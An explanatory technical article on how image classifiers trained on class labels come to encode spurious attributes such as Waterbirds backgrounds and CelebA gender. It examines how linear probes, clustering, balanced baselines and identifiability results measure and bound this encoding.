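# Why classifiers trained only on class labels encode spurious attributes, and what follows for finding and removing shortcuts

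## What does it mean for a classifier to encode an attribute it was never taught?

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes after training on labelled examples. The labels name only the class, but the network's internal activations often encode other facts about the picture too. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each image is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", and no label mentions the scenery. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) reports that a very simple second classifier, given only the trained network's activations, can tell a water background from a land one with about 89% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

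It is puzzling that a bird classifier encodes the background, because the training loss scores only the predicted bird type. This matters because, if a classifier relies on the background and encodes it in a form people can read, they may be able to find that reliance without having labelled backgrounds in advance, and perhaps remove it.

### Birds and hair

Sagawa and colleagues started from a collection of bird photographs that comes with a pixel-level outline of every bird. They cut the birds out and pasted them onto new scenes, either ocean or natural lake for water, and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Gulls, puffins, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds. Every other species is a landbird. In the training set they put 95% of each class on the matching background and the other 5% on the wrong one, which gives these counts:

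| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Bird and background match in 4,555 of the 4,795 images. That share is the agreement rate, p for short, and here it is 95.0%.

The background is a *spurious attribute*, meaning a property that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. The bird itself is the *core feature*. The images in each cell of the table form a *group*. The two large cells are *majority groups*, and the two small ones, where birds appear against the less common background for their class, are *minority groups*. A *shortcut* is a spurious attribute that a classifier's predictions depend on. The background is therefore a spurious attribute in Waterbirds regardless of which network is trained on it, but whether it is a shortcut depends on the network.

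Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its class label, and ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Groups appear nowhere in this formula. A classifier that ignored the bird and went by the scenery would be right on 95% of the training images while getting every minority image wrong, and an average hides that. Hence the habit of also reporting *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group does worst. To measure it on more than a handful of images, Sagawa and colleagues gave each class equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the validation and test sets. They then weighted the groups by their training proportions when they computed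 average accuracy.

The standard model was a ResNet-50, a common image network, initialized with pretrained weights. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It fit the training images perfectly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so the failure appears only on new images. When training was stopped early, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%, close to what the scenery-only classifier would score.

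The other running example, CelebA, uses real photographs of celebrity faces, 162,770 of them in the training set. The task is to say whether the hair is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as a binary label. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that women make up 94% of the blond images. The training set has 22,880 images of blond women and only 1,387 of blond men. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

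A single agreement rate describes the correlation in Waterbirds well but describes CelebA's badly, because in CelebA gender is much stronger evidence about hair color for men than for women. The dark-haired images split almost evenly between women (71,629) and men (66,874). About one man in fifty is blond, so being a man is strong evidence against blond hair. About one woman in four is blond, so being a woman is only weak evidence for it.

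### The network in two parts

It helps to cut a deep classifier just before its last layer. Everything up to the cut is a *feature extractor* h, which turns an image x into a list of numbers h(x), 2,048 of them in a ResNet-50. That list is the *representation*. What remains is a linear layer c, so the whole classifier is f(x) = c(h(x)). (Notation varies: Izmailov and colleagues use h for the linear layer.) For each class k the linear layer computes a score

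sₖ = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ,

a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters:

(w₁ − w₂) · h(x) + (b₁ − b₂).

The last layer therefore responds to only one direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The features can vary in any perpendicular direction without changing the output, so they can carry a great deal of information that the classifier doesn't use. Considering the features and the last layer separately also distinguishes two possible faults, poor features and poor weights on good features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson) attributes much of the failure on minority groups to the weights, which is why refitting only the last layer became a popular remedy.

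### Reading an attribute with a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed measuring what a representation holds by fitting a small classifier to it. For the Waterbirds background the recipe runs like this:

1. Train the network on bird labels in the usual way, then freeze it.
2. Run a set of images through it. For each image, store the representation h(x) together with the background label.
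3. Fit a linear classifier, softmax(W h(x) + b), to predict the background. Only W and b change.
4. Score this probe on images it has not seen, and compare the score with a baseline.

Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because no training signal flows back from the probe into the network. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima. They mostly use probes to predict the original classes from layers at different depths, but note that any other set of labels could be used instead.

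One reason to use a linear probe is that a more powerful one may compute the attribute itself instead of reading it from the representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check in which researchers give the probe random labels that it can only memorize. Linear probes tend to do much worse on those labels than on the real property, whereas non-linear probes often do well on both, which makes their successes hard to interpret. A second reason applies to the last representation, where a linear probe has the same form as the classifier's final layer, so that layer could pick out whatever the probe can if it had different weights.

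A probe's accuracy means little by itself because, as Belinkov stresses, it depends on the probe and the probing data as well as on the network and its training data. Alain and Bengio found that a probe could identify handwritten digits with only 2% error from the features of an untrained network with random weights. On Waterbirds images with the training set's mix of birds and backgrounds, a probe could predict the background with around 95% accuracy just by recognizing the bird. A probe therefore has to beat a proper baseline, with the class balanced or held fixed, before we can call an attribute *linearly recoverable*.

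### Finding groups with k-means

Unlike probing, clustering doesn't require anyone to have labelled the attribute. In the simplest method, k-means, the user first chooses how many clusters to look for, say two among the representations of all the landbirds. The algorithm places two centres, typically at random, and assigns each image to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its images. Some images may now be nearer to the other centre, so the algorithm repeats both steps until nothing changes. It eventually stops because no step increases the total squared distance between the images and their centres. The result depends on where the centres started, so people usually run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance.

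Background labels serve only as a final check of whether one cluster holds mostly land scenes and the other mostly water. If so, the background is *cluster-wise recoverable*. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) found such structure in several image tasks. In one, a network trained only to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones also separated benign images with a brightly coloured patch from those without one.

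They also found that plain k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. K-means minimizes the average squared distance between each point and the centre of its cluster, and separating a small group may reduce that distance very little. Suppose the two backgrounds within a class form round clouds, each with standard deviation σ, whose centres are a distance D apart, and the larger cloud holds a fraction p of the images. Dividing the class by background lowers the average squared distance by p(1 − p)D², while cutting it in half along an unrelated direction lowers it by 2σ²/π. With equal groups, dividing by background lowers it more once D exceeds about 1.6σ, but at p = 0.95 D must exceed about 3.7σ. A failed k-means run on Waterbirds may therefore reflect the small size of the minority groups, which have 184 and 56 training images, more than anything about the network.

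### Present, readable, clustered, used

"The network encodes the background" can mean at least four things, and papers slide between them.

| Claim | What it means for Waterbirds | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The representation carries some information about the background | Some decoder, however complicated, beats guessing |
| Linearly readable | A weighted sum of the features tells land from water | A linear probe beats its baseline with bird type balanced |
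| Clustered | Within a bird class, the images gather by background | Clustering without attribute labels recovers the backgrounds |
| Used | The class scores depend on the background | Changing the background alone changes the scores |

The claim that a layer contains information about the background is weak, because the raw pixels already contain that information. The data processing inequality implies that no layer can add to it. If x is the image, h(x) is a layer's output, z is the background, and I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), then I(z; h(x)) ≤ I(z; x). The network can only lose or rearrange information. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the image file printed in hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information as the photograph, but a person couldn't use it to spot the lion.

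A linear probe can also fail to find information that a network encodes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from language models, including representations of the days of the week that lie on a circle. It also describes a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at telling black stones from white (62–75% accuracy), but reached 99% on whether a stone belonged to the player about to move. A stone's colour can be worked out from that fact and whose turn it is, but the combination is not linear. A linear probe for colour can therefore do poorly even though the network encodes the information in another form.

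If k-means splits a class into two clusters that match the backgrounds, a linear probe can also separate the backgrounds within that class, because the boundary between two k-means clusters is flat. But k-means won't always find backgrounds that a probe can separate. A probe is trained on background labels, so it can easily detect a background that shifts the features slightly but reliably along one direction. K-means would miss that shift if pose or lighting spread the images much more widely along some other direction.

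Use is the claim people usually care about, and neither a probe nor a clustering algorithm tests it. Sevetlidis gives a short proof that good predictions cannot settle what a representation contains. Take any classifier c(h(x)), append an extra quantity q(x) to the representation, and let the final layer ignore it:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c′(u, v) = c(u).

Appending q leaves every prediction unchanged and makes q trivial to read. Sevetlidis appended each of the 39 other annotated attributes in CelebA, in turn, to a network that detects smiles. Probes then recovered every attribute perfectly, and no prediction about smiling changed. Nobody trains networks this way, so the construction shows what is possible, not what training tends to produce.

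Trained networks show a similar gap between the information a probe can read and the information the network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review and one of several recent works to warn about this gap, notes that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on a counting task performed by vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches called tokens. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap flipped answers, although probes recovered little about the count. These results concern individual tokens, some of them deep inside the network, so they don't carry over directly to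 the single vector that feeds a linear layer.

If changing only the background of an image changes the classifier's scores, the representation must carry some information about the background, because the final layer has no other input. Sohoni and colleagues argue similarly that if two kinds of image within a class had identical distributions in feature space, the classifier would have to be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land therefore implies that the representation separates them to some degree, but the gap alone doesn't show that the background is the cause.

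## How well can the attribute be read out, and how should this be measured?

A network trained on class labels tends to encode an attribute more clearly when the attribute is more strongly correlated with the class in the training data. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, measured this on coloured handwritten digits, where they could set the correlation. They grouped the ten digits into five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), assigned each class a colour, and gave that colour to a fraction p of its training images. The rest got other colours, so with five colours p = 0.2 means no correlation. They trained a small convolutional network to predict the class, then examined its last hidden layer on test digits with random colours.

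They used two measures. The *alignment loss* is the average distance between the representations of images that share a class but differ in colour. For two such groups G and G′ it is

(1 / |G||G′|) Σ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

summed over every x in G and x′ in G′. The other measure estimates the mutual information between the representation and the colour. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear probe that turns each representation zᵢ into a probability q(a | zᵢ) for every colour a, and computed

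(1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ q(a | zᵢ) log [q(a | zᵢ) / P(a)],

where P(a) is the overall share of that colour. They did the same for the class.

As p rose, the alignment loss and the colour information increased, while the class information and the worst-group accuracy fell. Because the test colours were random, the digit did not predict the colour, so the probe must have detected the colour itself. At p = 0.995 the network's average test accuracy was 20.1%, about what a classifier using only colour would get with five classes, so it is to be expected that colour is easy to read from this network.

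Both measures have weaknesses. Halving every feature halves the alignment loss, although a linear probe can still read out the attribute equally well. The information formula doesn't compare the probe's predictions with the true colours, so an overconfident probe raises the estimate even when its predictions are wrong. Zhang and colleagues also computed the estimate on the same images they used to fit the probe, which makes overconfidence more likely.

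The measures can also disagree. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues trained one network to minimize the alignment loss directly. Its alignment loss was low, at 0.216, but its representation still held 0.327 nats of information about the background (the maximum for an evenly split two-way attribute is 0.69). Their main method, which also pushes apart different types of bird on similar backgrounds, had a higher alignment loss, 0.602, but left only 0.002 nats. A third network, trained on class labels alone, held 0.484 nats about the background and 0.359 about the bird type. The maximum for bird type is roughly 0.53, because waterbirds make up a little over a fifth of the images. Relative to these maximums, the third network encoded the background about as fully as the bird type.

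### Scoring 95% without reading the background

Random test colours solved the problem, noted earlier, that a probe can score well just by recognizing the class. To see how large the effect can be, take two equally common classes, y = ±1, and an attribute a = ±1 that matches the class in a fraction p of the images. Suppose the representation encodes the class perfectly and nothing else about the attribute. A probe for the attribute can then do no better than answer â = y, and its accuracy is

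P(â = a) = P(y = a) = p.

At p = 0.95 it scores 95%. On images where each class has both attributes equally often, the same probe scores 50%.

The usual correction for imbalance, balanced accuracy, is not enough if it balances only the attribute. Averaging the accuracy on land scenes and the accuracy on water scenes gives both backgrounds equal weight, but most water scenes still contain waterbirds. What works is to average over all four groups. Suppose a probe's answers depend only on the class, and that it answers "water" for a fraction r of landbirds. It is then right on r of the landbirds on water and on 1 − r of the landbirds on land, which averages to one half whatever r is. The same holds for waterbirds, so every class-only probe scores exactly 50%. Here is how a probe that recognizes the bird perfectly and ignores the scenery would do on the Waterbirds training images:

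| Way of scoring the probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 95.0% |
| Average over the two backgrounds | 91.8% |
| Average over the four groups | 50.0% |

We can also test whether the probe distinguishes landbirds on water from landbirds on land, which keeps the class fixed. A convenient measure is AUROC, the probability that a random landbird on water gets a higher probe score than a random landbird on land. It is 0.5 if the probe scores contain no information beyond the class, and unequal group sizes don't shift it.

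The 89% that Sevetlidis reports for the Waterbirds background is therefore impressive if the probe's test images show each bird type on land and on water equally often, as those in the standard test set do. Zhang and colleagues report that a standard network's predictions matched the background with 94.7% accuracy. This is less impressive because their method applies these predictions to the training images, where a perfect bird classifier that ignored the background would match it 95.0% of the time. Their figure for gender in CelebA, 84.0%, is much better evidence. Women are the majority among both blond and dark-haired people in the training set, so no rule based on hair color alone can be more accurate than always guessing "woman", which is right 58.1% of the time.

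If only the test images are balanced, the background can look harder to read than it is. A background probe fitted to images in which bird and background are correlated can put weight on the bird as well, and that weight causes mistakes on balanced test images. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can do this even when the background features alone would separate the data perfectly. The images used to fit the probe should therefore also be balanced, or come from one class.

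*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows how much the fitting data matters when probing language models. Klein fitted probes to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', using data in which gender matched the usual one for the occupation 90% of the time. On one model, 65 of 70 probes scored nearly perfectly and were statistically equivalent to the best. Klein then had a language model change only the names, pronouns and gendered nouns in the biographies. This shifted a probe's score by an average of 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on the probe. When Klein removed the correlation between gender and occupation from the fitting data, the average shift was at most 8% in either direction.

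Correlation in the fitting data can create this dependence even when the two properties are naturally unrelated. In product reviews, people write "I" or "my" about equally often whether they are pleased or not. After Klein sampled reviews so that first-person wording was correlated with negative ones, probes for sentiment responded to the wording. Balancing the data did not always remove the effect. In restaurant reviews, probes for service quality still responded to edits about the food, by up to 28% of the gap on one model. The representation's directions for food and service overlap, so a probe for one partly picks up the other.

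Balancing also helps only with confounds that someone has thought of. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, to the activations of a pretrained ResNet-50. They then fitted a second probe for each object, using as positive examples only images that the first probe had misclassified, such as images without a horse that the horse probe had labelled as horses. On average, the second probes detected the actual object with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the first probes. Half the test images contained the object, so guessing would give 50%. *Probing the Probes* attributes the result to correlated features, such as typical surroundings. That is plausible, but the second probe's positive examples came from the first probe's errors, so the two were bound to be somewhat similar.

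### Gender in a hair-colour classifier

The baseline for a linear probe is much lower on CelebA than on Waterbirds. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to recognize blond hair, froze it, and fitted a probe for gender to the validation images. The probe's accuracy on the test images was 93.2% after standard training, and between 90.6% and 93.4% after five other training methods, most of them meant to reduce reliance on gender. Deng and colleagues warn that imbalance and the correlation with hair color affect raw accuracy, and they recommend testing within each class. Still, a probe that relied on hair color alone would score well below 93%.

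Some other high scores in the same experiment are probably not evidence that the networks encode the attribute. Across the twelve networks that Deng and colleagues compared, probes scored between 95.8% and 96.0% for pale skin and between 85.1% and 85.3% for narrow eyes. Such small differences between networks suggest that the probes predicted "no" for nearly everyone. Because that prediction is usually correct when an attribute is rare, a 93% score for a fairly common attribute can be much stronger evidence than a 96% score for a rare one.

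Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, tested whether gender can also be detected in a network's representations without a probe. They trained a network on hair color, ran k-means on its representations of the CelebA training images, and labelled each cluster with its most common hair color and its most common gender. *Purity* is the share of images that match their cluster's label. We added the first row below, which gives the purity without clustering, calculated from the group counts.

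| Number of clusters | Purity for gender | Purity for hair color |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 96.48% | 95.55% |
| 8 | 97.32% | 97.01% |
| 16 | 97.80% | 97.00% |

Le and colleagues stress that purity is higher for gender than for hair color, the class the network was trained on. The difference is under one point, but it understates how much more the clustering improves purity for gender. Because 85% of the images show dark hair, a single cluster (the first row) already has high purity for hair color. Going from one cluster to eight removes about 80% of the mismatches for hair color and about 94% of those for gender. Hair color could not have produced the gender clusters, since the dark-haired images divide almost evenly between women and men, so the clusters must separate men from women within the dark-haired class.

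Purity understated the result here, but when groups are unequal in size it can just as easily overstate it. Blond men are 0.85% of the training images. With eight clusters, 2.68% of images are in a cluster where the other gender dominates, which is about three times the number of blond men. Every blond man could therefore be in a women's cluster and the table would look the same, although blond men are the smallest group and the one that breaks the correlation. In Waterbirds, 95% of landbirds are on land, so any clustering of the landbirds, even a random one, has a background purity of at least 95%. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and reaches 100% when every image has its own. A more informative measure is how many images in each group fall in a cluster where their own attribute dominates.

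### Pictures of clusters

For age and beards, Le and colleagues provide a t-SNE plot instead of a purity score. The t-SNE algorithm arranges the images on a plane so that near neighbours in the full representation stay close together. In the plot, young people and people with beards occupy different regions of the dark-haired class. However, to make the plot easier to read, they left out everyone with more than one of the selected attributes, such as young men with beards. Such people are the most likely to fall between the regions, so leaving them out could create a gap that isn't in the data.

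Zhang and colleagues used UMAP, a method related to t-SNE, to show Waterbirds images separating by background after standard training. Both methods distort the structure of the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, and cites evidence that plots can also fail to show clusters that exist. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters look tighter and more pronounced. A plot can suggest a grouping, but the test for it has to use the original 2,048 features.

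### Comparing the probe with something simpler

Even a well-balanced probe doesn't show where the readable information came from. An untrained network can make some properties easy to read, as Alain and Bengio's digit experiment showed, so researchers should also fit the same probe to a network with random weights. Waterbirds classifiers usually start from weights pretrained on a large photo collection. Probing the pretrained network before it is trained on Waterbirds shows how readable the background already was.

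A third comparison uses the raw input. In the coloured digits, a weighted sum of pixel values can tell red from green, so a high score on the network's features shows only that training hasn't discarded the colour. For text, the equivalent comparison uses a classifier given word counts or similar surface features.

A probe that seems impressive can have almost no advantage in this comparison. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations just before it starts to answer reveal whether the answer will be right. Models do worse on events after their training data ends, so a probe could succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei therefore added obscure questions about earlier events and compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its wording and topic. For Qwen3-1.7B,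 the probe scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the best of these classifiers on all questions and 2.5 points lower on the obscure ones. Neither difference was larger than the normal variation between runs. The probe had a larger lead, 7.4 points, in telling refusals from wrong answers. Kazei also notes that choosing the best of 29 layers slightly favours the probe in such comparisons.

Other text probes clearly beat the surface features. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes identified which capabilities a request calls for with 94.0% accuracy, against 83.3% for word counts. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, accuracy fell to 60.5% for the probes and 38.6% for word counts. The probes evidently picked up more than vocabulary, but the size of the drop suggests that they also relied on it a good deal.

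### Control labels, capacity and sample size

A probe can also succeed by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check mentioned earlier, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed label for the probe to learn. It defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real labels, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

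Photographs have no equivalent of a repeated word, but the attribute labels can be shuffled instead. Shuffling them across the whole dataset shows how well a probe does with labels unrelated to the images. Shuffling them only within each class is stricter, because it preserves the correlation between bird and background. A probe fitted to those labels can still use the bird to predict them, so only the real probe's improvement over that score counts as reading the background. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control for language models, shuffling labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. The real probes' AUROC was higher by 0.28 on average for one model and 0.26 for the other. On Waterbirds the test images should still be balanced, because with the training mix a probe fitted to the shuffled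 labels would be able to reach 95%, leaving the real probe only five points to gain.

A more powerful probe is sometimes the right choice, because a linear one can miss an attribute, as it did with the colour of the Othello stones. *FairSplit* (2026) describes representations built from the image model CLIP's features and designed to hide a sensitive attribute. Linear probes got between 50% and 64% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but a small neural network could still recover the attribute.

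Balancing the groups discards images, which can leave too few to train a reliable probe. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training images, so a balanced sample contains 224, and each has 2,048 features. With so many more features than images, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 objects, each on 50 positive and 50 negative images, and none of the probes made any training errors. Probes should therefore be judged only by their accuracy on new images, but low accuracy may be due to a shortage of training images. The problem is worse in earlier layers, which have more features. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) calculates that a probe for 126 demographic groups on one early ResNet-50 layer would need 101 million parameters, too many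 to fit with the data available.

One can keep every image by reversing the prediction. One predicts the features from the bird and the background together, rather than the background from the features, then checks whether leaving out the background makes the prediction worse. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) takes this approach with speech and text models. The correlation between bird and background still makes the background effect harder to estimate. With equally common classes, the precision of the estimate is proportional to 4p(1 − p) times the number of images. At p = 0.95, 4p(1 − p) is 0.19, so measuring the effect as precisely as in a balanced dataset takes about five times as many images.

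## What does the final linear layer force the representation to contain?

Some of what a probe finds must be in the representation, given how the classifier behaves. If a network recognizes waterbirds more often on water than on land, its representations of the two groups must differ. Sohoni and colleagues add that the groups are more separable when the accuracy gap is larger. The gap sets a minimum for how well someone could tell the groups apart from their representations.

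### A minimum from the accuracy gap

Take a single class with two groups, A and B. The classifier has accuracy a on group A and a lower accuracy b on group B, so the gap is D = a − b. Now guess "group A" for every image the classifier gets right and "group B" for every image it gets wrong. This guess is correct for a fraction a of group A and a fraction 1 − b of group B, so its balanced accuracy is

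(a + 1 − b)/2 = (1 + D)/2.

Within a class, whether the classifier is right depends only on its output, which is computed from the representation h(x). If it is right on 95% of the examples with a spurious attribute and 70% of those without it, then guessing that the attribute is present when the classifier is right, and absent otherwise, gives a balanced accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 50% for chance. With two classes, the classifier is right when h(x) falls on one side of a flat boundary, so this guess is a linear probe.

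More generally, the best of all possible decoders has balanced accuracy (1 + T)/2, where T is the total variation distance between the groups. T is the largest difference, over all regions of feature space, between the share of group A and the share of group B that fall in the region. The shares differ by D in the region where the classifier is right, so T is at least D.

Sohoni and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups, on which a classifier has accuracies of 90% and 60%. The group with the higher accuracy makes up 60% of the correctly classified images, and the other group makes up 80% of the misclassified ones. These percentages depend on the group sizes, but the balanced accuracy of guessing an image's group from whether it was classified correctly (65% here) does not. Suppose a classifier had 95% accuracy on the 1,057 training images of waterbirds on water and 70%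 on the 56 of waterbirds on land. It would make about 53 errors on water and 17 on land, so about three quarters of its errors would come from the majority group.

Their calculation uses training accuracy, so it doesn't help once a network fits its training set perfectly, as Sagawa and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 did on Waterbirds. That network's worst-group accuracy on test images was 60.0%, so the gap there was at most 40 points and the guarantee at most 70%. The version they stopped early had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, so its guarantee could be as high as 97%.

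The classifier's output can also serve as a background probe for both classes at once, if we read "waterbird" as "water" and "landbird" as "land". Let D₁ be the accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and on land, and D₂ the gap between landbirds on land and on water. Averaged over the four groups, this probe scores

½ + (D₁ + D₂)/4.

It scores above 50% whenever the classifier does better on the majority groups overall. Any probe given only the true class scores 50%.

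### Why the minimum is low

The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' standard network had an average accuracy of 94.8%, and dark-haired men make up about 41% of the training images. If the test images have a similar mix, then even with every error on dark-haired men, the accuracy gap between dark-haired men and dark-haired women would be under 13 points, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of only about 56%. Yet the clusters that Le and colleagues found in their own hair-color network separated dark-haired men from dark-haired women with few exceptions.

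Accuracy also discards most of the information in the score, because it counts only which side of the decision boundary the score falls on. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread. If the groups' accuracies are 95% and 70%, their average scores are 1.64 and 0.52 standard deviations above the boundary. A threshold halfway between those averages would tell the groups apart with 71% balanced accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the boundary itself. A network could also score every waterbird on water at about 6 and every waterbird on land at about 3. The two groups would then have equal accuracy, although the background strongly affects the score and is easy to read from it. Sohoni and colleagues therefore also tried clustering images by the component of the representation perpendicular to the decision boundary, which retains the size of the score.

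The argument gives no guarantee for attributes that the classifier ignores. Sevetlidis proves that a property of the representation follows from a classifier's predictions only if it holds for every pairing of a representation and a final layer that gives those predictions. The lower bound of (1 + D)/2 meets this condition, but no upper bound below 100% can, as the smile detector with appended attributes showed.

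An accuracy gap between groups also doesn't identify which difference between them the network encodes. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two causes of unequal accuracy. The first is imbalance. In an example they construct, a linear classifier's accuracy on a rare group falls towards zero as the group's share of the data falls towards zero. The second is that some groups look more like the opposite class. If blond men in CelebA tended to have darker blond hair than blond women, a network that used only hair could still be less accurate on the men. Its representation would partly separate the two groups, but by shade of hair.

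### Why a linear probe can find it

Let s = w · h(x) + b be the difference in scores that decides between two classes, where h(x) is the representation. If replacing a land background with water changes the representation by Δh, then s changes by w · Δh. For s to rise by δ, the representation must move δ/‖w‖ along the direction of w. If the background reliably changes s in one direction, a linear probe can detect the background using w itself.

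This constraint applies only to the last representation. Earlier layers feed into nonlinear layers, which could decode a background encoded as, say, the product of two features. The final layer can't multiply features, so it can use the background only to the extent that the background shifts a weighted sum.

The direction w also carries information about the bird, however. Suppose the score is twice the bird type plus the background, with waterbird and water counting as +1, and landbird and land as −1:

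| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | −3 | −1 |
| Waterbird | 1 | 3 |

A threshold at 2 separates the backgrounds perfectly among waterbirds, and a threshold at −2 does so among landbirds. No single threshold works for both, and the best one classifies three of the four groups correctly. A probe needs a second direction in the representation to identify the background without being given the bird type, and the final layer does not require that direction to exist.

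The classifier's worst-group accuracy, g, limits how well its score alone can predict the background. Suppose a probe answers "water" whenever the score exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is at or above the classifier's own boundary, the probe answers "land" for every landbird on water that the classifier gets right. If it is at or below the boundary, the probe answers "water" for every waterbird on land that the classifier gets right. Either way, the probe is wrong on at least a fraction g of one group, so its average accuracy over the four groups is at most 1 − g/4. Reversing the probe's answers gives the same limit.

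If a network's worst-group accuracy is 60%, a probe that uses only the directions the final layer uses can score at most 85% on balanced test images. Sevetlidis's probe on Waterbirds scored about 89%. If its test images were balanced and the network's worst-group accuracy was close to the 60% of Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, the probe must have used directions that the final layer ignores.

### When the best classifier must recover hidden variables

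Training on class labels may force a network to encode the background in a direction of its own. Identifiability theory studies when a trained model must recover the hidden variables that generated its data, and two of its results apply to ordinary classifiers. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a classifier's representation is a linear function of all the hidden variables, so a linear probe could read every one of them.

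In their model, each image comes from a hidden vector z with d coordinates, which could represent properties such as position, size or color. The vector lies on a sphere of radius 1. Each class c has its own direction vᶜ on that sphere, and the probability density of z within the class is proportional to exp(κ vᶜ · z), so a larger κ means the class is more tightly clustered around vᶜ. A continuous function turns each z into a different image. All classes are equally common. The network has d features and a linear final layer, and training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy on the whole data distribution.

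Writing h(z) for the features of the image that z generates, the proof runs as follows:

1. Cross-entropy is lowest only when the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones for essentially every image.
2. Take the ratio of the probabilities of two classes, c and c′, on each side of that equality, then take logarithms. The normalizing terms cancel, which leaves β(wᶜ − wᶜ′) · h(z) = κ(vᶜ − vᶜ′) · z, where β is a scale factor that the network learns.
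3. Each pair of classes therefore ties one weighted sum of the features to one weighted sum of the hidden variables. If the differences between class directions span all d dimensions, these equations determine h completely, and h has to be linear.

The differences can span d dimensions only if there are at least d + 1 classes. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), earlier proofs typically have similar requirements, needing at least n + 1 or 2n + 1 classes or domains to identify n hidden variables. The paper offers an alternative based on different assumptions.

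Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data. They trained a network on the class labels, then measured the share of variance in the hidden variables that a linear map from the network's features could explain (R²).

| Hidden variables | Classes | κ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 65.5% |

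The theorem's assumptions hold in every row, so the lower scores reflect training that falls short of the ideal optimum. When classes are tight, coarse features are enough to bring the loss close to its minimum. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that the remaining gradient is then too weak, relative to its noise, for the network to learn the rest. They also trained networks on a related task, identifying individual training examples that were grouped into clusters. Recovery was very poor with 10 or 20 hidden variables and only ten clusters, which is fewer than the theorem requires.

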